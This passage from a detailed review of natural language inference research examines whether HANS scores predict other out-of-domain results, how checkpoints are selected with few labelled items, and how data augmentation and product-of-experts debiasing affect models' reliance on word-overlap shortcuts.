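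*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) judges selection on the test set more harshly, calling it bad practice. It found that almost all published methods for one visual question answering benchmark relied on it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the gap between the two selection rules as possible leakage of test information. By that measure, leakage could account for as much as ten points in the OPT table. The paper recommends using several test domains at once, since it is harder to fit them all.

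Zhou and colleagues chose BERT-base checkpoints using 80% of the HANS items and tested them on the other 20%. The average score was 64.3%, compared with 61.6% when they chose checkpoints by MNLI accuracy. This 2.7-point gain can't come from testing on the items used for selection, though both parts contain sentences from the same templates. Selection also required 24,000 labelled items. Scores varied almost as much between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points instead of 1.6.

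### Are 50 labelled items enough?

Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that choosing checkpoints on a full evaluation set is unrealistic, so they also tested a small one. For the three OPT-13B runs mentioned earlier, they scored the checkpoints both on all the out-of-domain items and on 50 random ones. The two scores had a correlation of 0.99 during fine-tuning, and Mosbach and colleagues conclude that 50 items are enough to find the best checkpoint in a run.

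This is surprising, because a score on 50 items has a standard error of about 7 points. Suppose that half of a run's checkpoints truly score 50% and the other half 90%, which is a very large swing. If each checkpoint were tested on a new random sample of 50 items, the correlation would be only about 0.96, and smaller swings would lower it further.

This is probably because all the checkpoints were tested on the same 50 items. If these happen to be easy, every checkpoint's score goes up, and a shift that affects all the scores equally doesn't change a correlation.

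HANS is built from templates, which also helps. Zhou and colleagues found that BERT's answers to items from the same template tend to change together. Over ten runs, its HANS score had a standard deviation of 1.51 points, whereas it would have been 0.10 if the answers to different items had varied independently. The lexical overlap group has ten templates, so 50 random items include about five from each. When a model changes its answers to a whole template, about a tenth of the items change in both the small set and the full one.

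Fifty items can therefore separate a checkpoint that mostly avoids the heuristic from one that doesn't, but they are much less reliable when checkpoints have similar scores. If two checkpoints have true scores of 60% and 65%, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the items, a set of 50 would tie them or rank the worse one higher about a quarter of the time. A test set with more varied sentences might also need more items, since fewer of a model's answers would change together.

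The standard error of 7 points still applies to the score, so a user who uses 50 items to pick a checkpoint shouldn't report its accuracy on those same items. In the earlier example, if each checkpoint's score also had an independent error of 7 points, the chosen checkpoint would on average score 68% on those items, while its true accuracy would average about 59%.

### Training on the labelled items instead

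Anyone who has 50 labelled out-of-domain items could also train on them. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, make this objection to research on weak supervision, where models learn from error-prone labels. Many of these methods also use a set of correctly labelled items, but only to choose checkpoints and settings. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on these items instead. With about ten or more items per class, this worked better than one of the strongest weak supervision methods on most of their classification datasets. With fewer than five per class, using the items for selection worked better.

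The benchmark *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) uses the same standard. It counts weak supervision as useful only if the resulting model clearly beats one trained on the validation labels alone.

Fifty HANS items would give about 25 per label, which is above the threshold. But the eight datasets in the 2023 study cover topics, sentiment, question types, relations and names, not inference. The study also compared training on clean labels with training on noisy ones, whereas a few-shot NLI model already has correct labels, though for a different kind of sentence.

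Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*. To get models with a range of HANS scores, they took a RoBERTa-large model already trained on MNLI and trained it briefly on small batches that included HANS items. Its accuracy on the subsequence items rose from 66.8% to 79.5% after 50 updates and to 99.8% after 150. On the constituent items, it rose from 57.8% to 62.5% and 99.4% at the same points.

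If a high HANS score were the only goal, it would be better to use the labels for training. But HANS would then be in-domain and could no longer show how the model handles sentences unlike its training data.

### Ranking models from ten examples

Singhal and colleagues built these models to test whether ten labelled items are enough to tell which of two models will do better out-of-domain. They drew hundreds of random sets of ten items and counted how often each method ranked a pair correctly.

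The simplest method is to compare accuracy on the ten items. Singhal and colleagues also tried feature attribution, which estimates how much each word contributed to a model's answer. For the subsequence items, they compared the contributions of the words the two sentences share. For the constituent items, they measured the contribution of words such as "unless", which a model has to take into account to get these items right.

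| Method | Subsequence: pairs ranked correctly | Constituent: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ten items | 90.6% | 81.6% |
| Best attribution measure | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| Model's confidence in its answers | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Random choice | 51.4% | 49.6% |

The 90.6% figure is high in large part because of the choice of models. Their true scores on the subsequence items ranged from 67% to nearly 100%, so many of the pairs were far enough apart for even a very noisy test to separate them. Accuracy on ten items has a standard error of about 16 points.

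The advantage of attribution is less secure. The table's figures use SHAP, which Singhal and colleagues chose from three techniques because it had worked best in their experiments. With either of the other two, no attribution measure beat plain accuracy on HANS. A user would also have to know which heuristic to look for before choosing a measure.

Ranking different kinds of model was harder. When Singhal and colleagues compared RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, ranking them by accuracy on ten items put only 61% of pairs in the right order, averaged over HANS and PAWS. The best attribution measures reached 83%, but there were only three pairs of models per dataset. On PAWS, some measures ranked the same model higher in nearly every sample, whether or not it was the better one, so they reflected a difference between the models that didn't reliably correspond to accuracy.

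### Estimates without labels

Other methods need only unlabelled items from the new domain. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer. For many collections of neural networks, out-of-domain agreement rises linearly with in-domain agreement, and accuracy follows nearly the same line. For example, if pairs of models with 90% agreement in-domain have 70% agreement on the new items, and pairs with 80% have 60%, then a model with 85% in-domain accuracy should score about 65% on the new items.

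This works only if the models differ enough. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that, among fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, only random starting weights for the classifier head reliably produced the pattern. Pattern-based fine-tuning has no such head, so the alternative is to combine models pretrained on different data, which also showed the pattern.

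The inventors of this approach don't claim that it works everywhere, and HANS is a difficult case for it. A line based on in-domain accuracy could not have distinguished between McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT models. Models that share a heuristic also agree when they are wrong. Two models that accept every hypothesis with full word overlap would agree on all of HANS, and each would score 50%.

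## Does a good HANS score predict good scores on other out-of-domain tests?

HANS tests models on sentences built from templates, but researchers who report a high score tend to conclude that the model has learned inference rather than shortcuts and will cope with other unfamiliar data too. In December 2025, Boglioni and colleagues tested this assumption by scoring the same few-shot fine-tuned models on HANS and six other out-of-domain test sets. They found no stable relationship between the scores. Good scores on one test went with good scores on another for some combinations of model and training data but not for others.

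### How the other tests were built

PAWS is the test most like HANS, because word overlap is a poor predictor of the right answer in it too. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built it to fill a gap much like the one in MNLI, a shortage of pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. A large collection of question pairs from Quora has about 1,000 pairs made of exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. To get more non-paraphrases, they wrote a program that swaps words or names of the same kind within a sentence and keeps the result if a language model scores it as natural enough. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" Swapping usually changes the meaning, so for sentences from Wikipedia they added pairs made by translating into German and back, which usually preserves it. Five people then judged each pair.

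BERT trained on Quora question pairs scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs and 33% on PAWS pairs. Only 31% of the PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT must have labelled nearly all the PAWS pairs as paraphrases, just as it labelled nearly every HANS hypothesis as entailed.

PAWS tests whether two sentences are paraphrases, whereas HANS tests whether one entails the other. Paraphrases have to mean the same thing, but entailment can hold in only one direction, and it isn't clear what it would mean for one question to entail another. PAWS therefore differs from HANS in its labelling rule as well as its sentences, so a model could lose points on PAWS without making any mistake about inference.

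ANLI does not target a single heuristic. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a label and asked them to write a hypothesis that would fool a model. The workers saw the model's answer immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people checked the hypotheses that fooled the model, and the test set contains only confirmed errors. In one passage, melee weapons are described as being for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The model wrongly accepted the hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat.

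The workers wrote examples meant to fool BERT-large in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the next two. The premises are much longer than in SNLI, typically several sentences. They come from Wikipedia in the first two rounds and from more varied sources in the third, including some passages from RTE.

Even within ANLI, progress on one round need not carry over to the next. RoBERTa's score on round one rose from 54.0% to 68.7% when Nie and colleagues added that round's training data, but its score on round two fell from 24.2% to 19.3%. This was partly because the workers had written round two to fool models trained this way.

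*SCITAIL* (Khot, Sabharwal and Clark, 2018) made hypotheses out of multiple-choice science questions and their answers, and took premises from web pages. For example, the premise "Earth orbits Sun, and rotates once per day about axis" entails the clumsily worded hypothesis that the Earth rotates on its axis "once times in one day". According to the Allen Institute for AI's *SciTail Dataset* page, nobody wrote either sentence for an entailment task or with the other sentence in mind. The habits of crowd workers that help models on SNLI and MNLI should therefore help less on SciTail.

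WNLI tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Wang and colleagues made it from Winograd schemas, which are sentences where this takes some understanding of the situation, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The hypothesis replaces the pronoun with one of the things it could refer to. "The trophy is too big" follows and "The suitcase is too big" doesn't, though both use only words from the premise. As in HANS, word overlap doesn't help to find the answer, but in WNLI grammar alone isn't enough either.

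RTE, which pools data from four competitions, is the most conventional of the five. Some of its labels are uncertain. According to *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), annotators agreed on 80% of the test items in the first competition and 97% in the last.

### Scores with 128 training examples

Boglioni and colleagues ran all the tests on the same OPT and OLMo2 checkpoints that produced the HANS scores given earlier. Whichever of SNLI and MNLI they hadn't used for training served as the sixth extra test. These are the average accuracies after training on 128 SNLI examples:

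| Model | SNLI (in-domain) | MNLI | RTE | SciTail | WNLI | ANLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 94.2 | 78.6 | 66.4 | 74.1 | 50.4 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 94.3 | 78.2 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| OPT-13B | 95.3 | 82.0 | 65.3 | 70.2 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 48.6 |
| OPT-30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 70.7 | 76.8 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 58.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 90.6 | 70.7 | 61.0 | 56.9 | 59.3 | 56.3 | 61.8 | 64.6 |
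| OLMo2-13B | 80.4 | 61.4 | 55.8 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| OLMo2-32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 70.9 | 60.7 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 69.6 |

And after training on 128 MNLI examples:

| Model | MNLI (in-domain) | SNLI | RTE | SciTail | WNLI | ANLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 81.6 | 72.7 | 62.5 | 65.8 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 51.7 | 46.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 84.7 | 83.7 | 64.3 | 70.7 | 50.7 | 49.2 | 55.5 | 47.3 |
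| OPT-13B | 87.3 | 83.9 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 50.9 | 52.3 | 57.0 | 48.5 |
| OPT-30B | 89.0 | 86.8 | 71.2 | 74.7 | 50.7 | 53.0 | 59.3 | 48.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 75.1 | 67.1 | 63.1 | 55.0 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 52.7 | 59.1 |
| OLMo2-13B | 61.2 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 57.0 | 52.4 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 54.7 |
| OLMo2-32B | 87.4 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 53.7 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 61.5 | 66.9 |

OPT-30B, trained on SNLI, gets 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS. It has the best HANS score of the OPT models, 58.8%, but does no better than the others on PAWS. OLMo2-32B does much better than OPT-30B on both HANS (66.7%) and PAWS (69.6%), but gets only 60.7% on SciTail, where even the smallest OPT model gets 74.1%.

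In both tables, every OLMo2 model scores higher than every OPT model on PAWS and WNLI, but lower on SciTail. As the number of SNLI training examples increases from 32 to 128, OLMo2-32B's in-domain accuracy rises from 67.7% to 98.0%, but its SciTail score falls slightly, from 61.5% to 60.7%. OPT-30B's SciTail score rises from 60.9% to 76.8%.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude from the tables that, for every test set, at least one model generalises successfully. That is a generous reading of the results on HANS and ANLI, where the best scores are 66.7% and 68.3%. They also write that OPT-30B beats all other models on most test sets after MNLI training, but in their results it leads on three of the seven out-of-domain sets and OLMo2-32B leads on the other four.

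### Would HANS have picked the right model?

The next table gives the correlation across these seven models between the HANS column and each of the other columns, calculated from the averages above. Its last column leaves out one model.

| Correlation of HANS with | Trained on SNLI | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI, without OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| WNLI | 0.91 | 0.56 | −0.36 |
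| PAWS | 0.89 | 0.34 | −0.43 |
| RTE | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| The other of SNLI and MNLI | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| SciTail | −0.54 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

After SNLI training, HANS scores seem to be a good guide to scores on the other adversarial tests, but a useless or misleading one to scores on the conventional tests. After MNLI training, the pattern is nearly reversed, and dropping one model flips the sign of the correlation with HANS for PAWS and WNLI. Seven models from two families are too few to settle what HANS predicts, but these results show that a correlation found in one such table may not hold in another.

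### What counts as chance

Boglioni and colleagues give 50% as chance performance for every test set, but a model that always gives the same answer can score well above or below that. They don't specify which of the two parts of PAWS they used. Paraphrases make up 31% of the Quora part and 44% of the much larger Wikipedia part, so always answering No scores 69% on the Quora part and 56% on the Wikipedia part. OLMo2-32B's 69.6% would be well above this baseline on the Wikipedia part but barely above it on the Quora part. If they used the Wikipedia part, the OPT models' 46–49% after MNLI training is only a little above the 44% a model would get by always answering Yes, as it would if it followed word overlap.

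SciTail scores are harder to interpret because it is unclear how neutral items were handled. The dataset-hosting site Hugging Face lists 10,101 pairs labelled "entails", 16,925 labelled "neutral" and no contradictions. Boglioni and colleagues say that they removed neutral items from their data. If they did so here, only entailments remained, and a SciTail score is just the share of items on which the model answered Yes. The difference between the families might then show little more than that OPT answers Yes more readily than OLMo2, which would also lower OPT's scores on PAWS. If they instead kept the neutral items and counted them as No, a model that always answered No would score about 63%, more than OLMo2-32B's 60.7%.

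### Partial correlation

A more basic problem with comparing models is that a better model tends to be better at everything, so almost any two tests will rank a weak and a strong model the same way. Within one fine-tuning run, two tests can also show a high correlation just because both improve with training. At the start, the model hasn't learned what Yes and No mean in this task, so all its scores are near 50%, and most of them rise as it learns.

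A bad run has the same effect, because a run that barely learned the task will do badly on nearly every test. After training on MNLI, OLMo2-32B scores 81.8% on SNLI, with a spread of 24.8 points over three runs. If that spread is a standard deviation, two runs probably scored around 96% and the third close to chance.

Boglioni and colleagues therefore use partial correlation, which removes what the in-domain score already predicts. At each checkpoint $t$ of a run they record the in-domain score $s_t^{\text{in}}$ and the score $s_t^{d}$ on every out-of-domain test $d$. They then fit a function $f^d$ that predicts the second from the first, and take the difference between the actual and the predicted score:

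$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t^{\text{in}})$$

This residual is positive when the model does better on test $d$ than its in-domain score would suggest. The partial correlation between tests $A$ and $B$ is the ordinary correlation between their residuals:

$$\rho^{A,B} = \text{corr}(e^{A}, e^{B})$$

In an example with invented scores for four checkpoints, the straight lines fitted to test A and test B both happen to predict 50, 54, 58 and 62.

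| In-domain | Test A | Test B | Predicted for both | Residual A | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51 | 49 | 50 | +1 | −1 |
| 70 | 53 | 55 | 54 | −1 | +1 |
| 80 | 57 | 59 | 58 | −1 | +1 |
| 90 | 63 | 61 | 62 | +1 | −1 |

The raw correlation between A and B is 0.90, because both rise with the in-domain score. After controlling for the in-domain score, the partial correlation is −1, so whenever the model does better than expected on A, it does worse than expected on B.

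The example also shows that the correlation between residuals can depend heavily on the choice of $f$. Test A improves slowly and then faster, while test B does the reverse, both along smooth curves. If $f$ can be a curve, it fits both tests exactly and leaves no residuals to correlate. In their main results, Boglioni and colleagues use generalised additive models, which fit such curves. They also tried straight lines and report that the choice made only a minor difference.

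Partial correlation is well suited to someone who has fine-tuned a model, already knows its in-domain score, and wants to know whether a HANS score would help predict its other out-of-domain scores. It is less suited to deciding whether two tests measure the same ability. If being good at inference raises the in-domain score as well as the scores on both tests, controlling for the in-domain score removes some of what the tests have in common.

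### No consistent sign

Boglioni and colleagues calculated partial correlations for every pair of test sets, for each model and each training set. Two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The average over all pairs didn't increase with model size, and training on SNLI and MNLI gave broadly similar results. They conclude that the relationship depends on the model and training data as well as on the test sets themselves, and they recommend basing any claim about generalisation on several test sets.

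The recommendation is sound, but the partial correlations support it less strongly than the plain scores do, because noise would also produce a mix of positive and negative values. Seven out-of-domain tests make 21 pairs, so seven models and two training sets give 294 partial correlations for the 128-example runs alone. If all the true values were zero, about half of the estimates would be positive and half negative, and some would be large.

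How large depends on how much independent data there is, and there isn't much. Each value comes from three runs, and neighbouring checkpoints in a run have similar residuals. Suppose a run has 60 checkpoints and each residual has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it. A standard approximation puts the number of effectively independent points at

$$60 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^2}{1 + 0.9^2} \approx 6.$$

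With six points, the correlation between two unrelated series has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so values of 0.5 or −0.5 could easily arise by chance. Chance correlations this large are probably more common for OLMo2, whose scores change smoothly during training, than for OPT, whose scores jump around.

Many of the pairs also include a test on which the model has learned almost nothing. After SNLI training, OPT-30B scores within about three points of 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, and 15 of its 21 pairs include at least one of these tests. If a model is guessing on a test, its residuals on that test are mostly noise and can't be used to find what the test has in common with HANS.

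Answer bias could also produce real but uninteresting correlations. If an update makes a model answer Yes on another 10% of all items, regardless of whether Yes is right, its HANS score stays the same, because half of the HANS items are entailments. Its score falls by about one point on the Wikipedia part of PAWS. On SciTail, it falls by 2.5 points if the neutral items are included and rises by 10 points if they are removed. The sign of the partial correlation between PAWS and SciTail could therefore depend on whether the SciTail data include the neutral items.

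The models may also have seen some of the test sets in pretraining. Boglioni and colleagues checked for this with two methods and got inconclusive results in most cases, though they think outright memorisation is unlikely. This exposure would matter most for explaining the gap between the model families, because OLMo2 would have scored about the same as it did if its pretraining text contained many solved examples from PAWS, ANLI and WNLI but few from SciTail.

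Even so, the lack of a pattern suggests that HANS and the other tests do not all measure one general ability to generalise. If they did, the partial correlations should be mostly positive despite the noise, at least for a model such as OLMo2-32B that is above chance on most of the tests. Boglioni and colleagues found no such tendency in either family. A stricter answer would need many more runs per model, with one checkpoint from each run.

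### Rankings across many models

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) compares test sets across many models, instead of across the checkpoints of one, to test whether tests of the same ability rank models in the same order. It studies compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar words and structures in new ways, although Boglioni and colleagues describe it as a study of NLI. The tasks are to turn sentences into action sequences, logical formulas or database queries.

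Sun and colleagues trained six kinds of model on 18 versions of four datasets. They compared the resulting model rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average over all pairs of test sets was 0.22. Ignoring ties, two tests agreed on which of two models was better about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Repeating the same test with new random seeds gave 0.76, or about 88% agreement. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of tests reached 0.7.

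The choice of sentences affected agreement between tests at least as much as the kind of generalisation did. Average agreement was 0.38 between tests that used the same dataset but defined novelty differently, and 0.32 between tests that defined it the same way but used different datasets. Agreement was 0.54 among tests written by people, 0.22 among tests generated by rules, and 0.19 between the two kinds. Because HANS is a generated test, this is a reason to doubt that it ranks models as natural text would, though the result comes from different tasks and only six kinds of model.

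Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of models in *GLUE-X*. They trained 19 models on each of eight GLUE tasks and scored them out-of-domain. On most tasks, models with higher in-domain scores tended to have higher out-of-domain scores too, but on one paraphrase task they tended to have lower ones. The paper doesn't compare the out-of-domain tests with each other, but readers can do so from its published scores. One score combines SciTail and HANS for models trained on RTE, and another combines SNLI, MNLI's mismatched items and a third NLI dataset for the same models trained on MNLI.

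Across the 19 models, these two scores have a correlation of 0.83, which looks like good evidence that generalisation carries over. But each also has a correlation of about 0.91 with the model's average in-domain score on GLUE. When the relationships are straight lines, the partial correlation follows from the three raw ones:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{Ax}\,r_{Bx}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{Ax}^2)(1 - r_{Bx}^2)}}$$

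Here $x$ is the GLUE average, and the result is about zero. Once we know how good a model is in general, its score on one group of tests doesn't help us predict its score on the other. The estimate is rough because it uses only 19 models. Combining HANS with SciTail is also a problem, because an average of the two would hide the kind of difference that separates OPT from OLMo2.

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters on full datasets to see which tests still cause trouble. Some tests no longer do; for example, T5-11B trained on MNLI scores 91.5% on MNLI and 90.2% on SNLI. Across several tasks, they found 14 combinations of training and test data for which at least one model scores above 90% in-domain and loses no more than three points out-of-domain. They advise against using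 these combinations to study robustness.

The challenge sets gave very different results. These are the best scores that any model managed among those with at least 85% in-domain accuracy:

| Test | Best score |
|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap items | 98.9% |
| HANS, constituent items | 71.2% |
| HANS, subsequence items | 70.3% |
| ANLI, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 66.0%, 53.5%, 49.6% |
| PAWS, Quora part (models trained on Quora pairs) | 50.9% |

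The best score in each row may belong to a different model, so the table doesn't show how any single model's scores relate to each other. But each best score is an upper limit for all the models. T5-11B got nearly all the lexical overlap items right after training on SNLI, and DeBERTa-v3-base, with only 184 million parameters, did almost as well after training on MNLI. Neither can have scored above about 71% on the other two parts of HANS. So a near-perfect score on the lexical overlap items, the only ones Mosbach and colleagues used, doesn't guarantee a good score on the rest of HANS.

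## Does training against the heuristics make models generalise better?

MNLI contains few pairs that contradict the overlap heuristics, so the obvious remedy is to add some. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates as HANS, none of them identical to a HANS item, and added them to MNLI's training set. The additions were about 8% of the size of MNLI, but among training pairs with full word overlap, they reduced the share on which the lexical overlap heuristic is right from 89% to about 53%.

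BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without the extra pairs. ESIM did about as well on HANS, and SPINN got at least 90% in every group. Decomposable Attention got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap items right, since it can't use word order. With the extra pairs, MNLI accuracy fell by three points for SPINN and six for Decomposable Attention.

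So most of the models could learn to handle these sentences. But HANS was no longer an out-of-domain test for them, and BERT could have got 100% by learning the answer for each of the 30 templates.

### Leaving some templates out

To check this, McCoy and colleagues divided the 30 templates into five groups of six and repeated the experiment once per group, leaving that group out of the training data and testing on it. Averaged over all 30 templates, BERT got 73% of the entailed items and 56% of the non-entailed items right, or about 64% overall. BERT trained on MNLI alone had scored 97% and 12%, or 55% overall. The extra pairs therefore helped with constructions they didn't include, but most of the jump to 100% depended on having seen the template.

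The results behind the average vary widely. The extra pairs included neither the entailed nor the non-entailed template for any of the six constructions in the next table.

| Construction left out | MNLI only: entailed | MNLI only: non-entailed | With the other templates: entailed | With the other templates: non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (lexical overlap) | 100% | 25% | 100% | 97% |
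| Relative clause (lexical overlap) | 99% | 18% | 100% | 84% |
| Opening adverb | 100% | 8% | 96% | 84% |
| Clause after a verb such as "knew" or "said" | 99% | 22% | 43% | 98% |
| Clause after "because", "unless" and similar words | 100% | 50% | 3% | 100% |
| Main clause next to such a clause | 100% | 0% | 97% | 17% |

The first three rows show successful generalisation. BERT learned to treat "Certainly the lawyers resigned" and "Probably the lawyers resigned" differently, although none of the extra pairs began with an adverb. It probably already encoded the adverbs' meanings, and the other templates trained it to use such words.

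The extra training failed on the fifth row. BERT had partly distinguished between these clauses before, but afterwards it rejected nearly all of them, including "The banker ran" after "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors".

BERT failed in another way on passives. When the only passives in the extra pairs were non-entailed, it scored 0% on entailed passives, and when they were all entailed, it scored 0% on non-entailed ones. In both runs it gave the new passives the label of those it had trained on, so it had replaced the overlap heuristic with an equally shallow rule about passives.

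McCoy and colleagues also gave BERT a test that Dasgupta and colleagues built in 2018 from comparatives, sentences of the form "X is more cheerful than Y". HANS has no comparatives, and its vocabulary is different. Training on the extra pairs raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed items from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT still got all the entailed items right, so it hadn't just become more likely to answer "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues suspect that accuracy rose less on long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

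This is the best evidence that the extra training helped beyond HANS. However, the comparatives still test word overlap, the heuristic the new pairs were written to counter. In *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, Zhou and Bansal (2020) also added data to counter both word overlap and words typical of contradictions, and found that this could not fully remove either bias.

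### Product of experts

Adding data works only if someone can write or generate the missing pairs. Product of experts uses the training data as it is and changes what the model learns from it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, applied it to HANS in three steps:

1. Train a weak model that sees only the suspected shortcut. Theirs was a linear classifier with a few features, such as whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise and what share of them do.
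2. Freeze the weak model and train the main model, here BERT. For each training pair, multiply the two models' probabilities label by label and calculate the loss from the result.
3. Discard the weak model and test the main model alone.

If $p_c$ is the main model's probability for label $c$ and $b_c$ is the weak model's, the combined probability is

$$\hat{p}_c = \frac{p_c\, b_c}{\sum_k p_k\, b_k}.$$

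Suppose there are two labels and the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, so the weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.9. The main model gives each label 0.5.

| Correct label | Main model | Weak model | Combined | Loss | Loss without the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Non-entailment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.69 |

(The first three columns of numbers are probabilities of the correct label.)

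Training raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to one minus the combined probability. This difference is 0.1 in the first row and 0.9 in the second, so one counterexample has as much influence as nine pairs that fit the heuristic. Without the weak model, the difference would be 0.5 in both rows.

MNLI has 2,158 full-overlap pairs that fit the heuristic and 261 that don't, so a weak model that has learned these frequencies gives entailment a probability of 0.892. The total push on an undecided main model is then 2,158 × 0.108 ≈ 233 towards entailment and 261 × 0.892 ≈ 233 away from it. In ordinary training the totals would be 1,079 and about 131. Because the two pushes now cancel exactly, the main model doesn't learn to prefer entailment from full overlap alone, and it can lower its loss further only by finding something else that separates the two groups.

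This balance needs counterexamples, and a random sample of 128 MNLI pairs usually contains none. Without them, the method still reduces the influence of pairs that fit the heuristic, but no examples train the model against it. The product-of-experts results below all come from training on all of MNLI, so they may not apply to few-shot fine-tuning.

The method can also overcorrect. Its derivation assumes that, for a given label, the shortcut is independent of everything else in the pair. Clark and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption by adding artificial tokens to MNLI. One token usually indicated the correct label, and another showed when the first was random. On items where the first token was random, the main model had learned to favour the other labels. It gave the label the token indicated an average probability of only 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it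 33%.

### Gains on HANS and losses elsewhere

In Clark and colleagues' experiments, training BERT-base with product of experts raised its HANS score from 62.4% to 67.9% and lowered its MNLI score from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method did slightly better, with 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI. It weights each training pair by one minus the probability the weak model assigns to the correct label. Scores varied a lot between runs, so the simpler method may not actually be better.

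Neither method had settings tuned on HANS. Clark and colleagues did tune a third method on HANS, because they had no other suitable data for choosing the strength of its added penalty, but it still reached only 66.2%. All three methods used knowledge of HANS, however, because the weak model's features describe the heuristics that HANS tests. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) trained BERT and other models against several weak models and got the largest gains on HANS with one designed around word overlap. A weak model that read only the hypothesis helped less.

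To find out what happens to other shortcuts, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT-base against three weak models in turn, one each for word overlap, cues in the hypothesis and sentence length.

| Test | Ordinary training | Against overlap | Against hypothesis cues | Against length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
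| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| SNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 72.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| MNLI items with misleading patterns in the hypothesis | 73.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| Items with misleading word pairs | 65.4 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| Items that depend on word meanings, such as antonyms | 85.6 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
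| Average of four general inference tests | 58.0 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 80.9 |

Training against overlap raised the HANS score by seven points but lowered the score on items with misleading patterns in the hypothesis by nearly four. A model that can rely less on overlap may rely more on other cues. Training against length lowered the HANS score by four points. None of the three versions improved the average on the general tests (RTE, SciTail, SICK and GLUE's diagnostic set). Many of the other differences are about a point, which could be chance.

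Liu and colleagues trained BERT against all three shortcuts at once by multiplying in the predictions of all three weak models, but it scored 61.5% on HANS, less than with ordinary training. They did better by training three models separately, each against one shortcut with the simpler weighting method, and combining their answers. The combined models scored 72.5% on HANS, 58.1% on the general tests and 84.5% on MNLI. However, combining several models often raises accuracy whatever they were trained against.

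Rajaee and colleagues found that existing debiasing methods, which target errors on pairs with high word overlap, did not stop models from making the opposite error of rejecting hypotheses just because they share few words with the premise.

### Discovering the shortcuts automatically

All these methods require someone to know which shortcut to look for. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava published UNMASK, which searches for shortcuts automatically. GPT-4o generates surface patterns from MNLI pairs without their labels, writing each pattern as a line of code that can check any pair. Statistical tests then select the patterns that are associated with a particular label. In the MNLI experiment, this reduced 625 candidates to ten.

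The next step tested whether each pattern influenced the trained model, since a pattern can correlate with a label without doing so. GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same, and the researchers measured the drop in the probability the model assigned to the associated label. BERT-base used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa-base used six. Three of the patterns were versions of word overlap, and removing them lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points on average.

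The patterns can then serve as the features of the weak model in product of experts. BERT-base's scores, averaged over three runs, were:

| Test | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.6% | 83.7% |
| SNLI | 80.1% | 80.2% |
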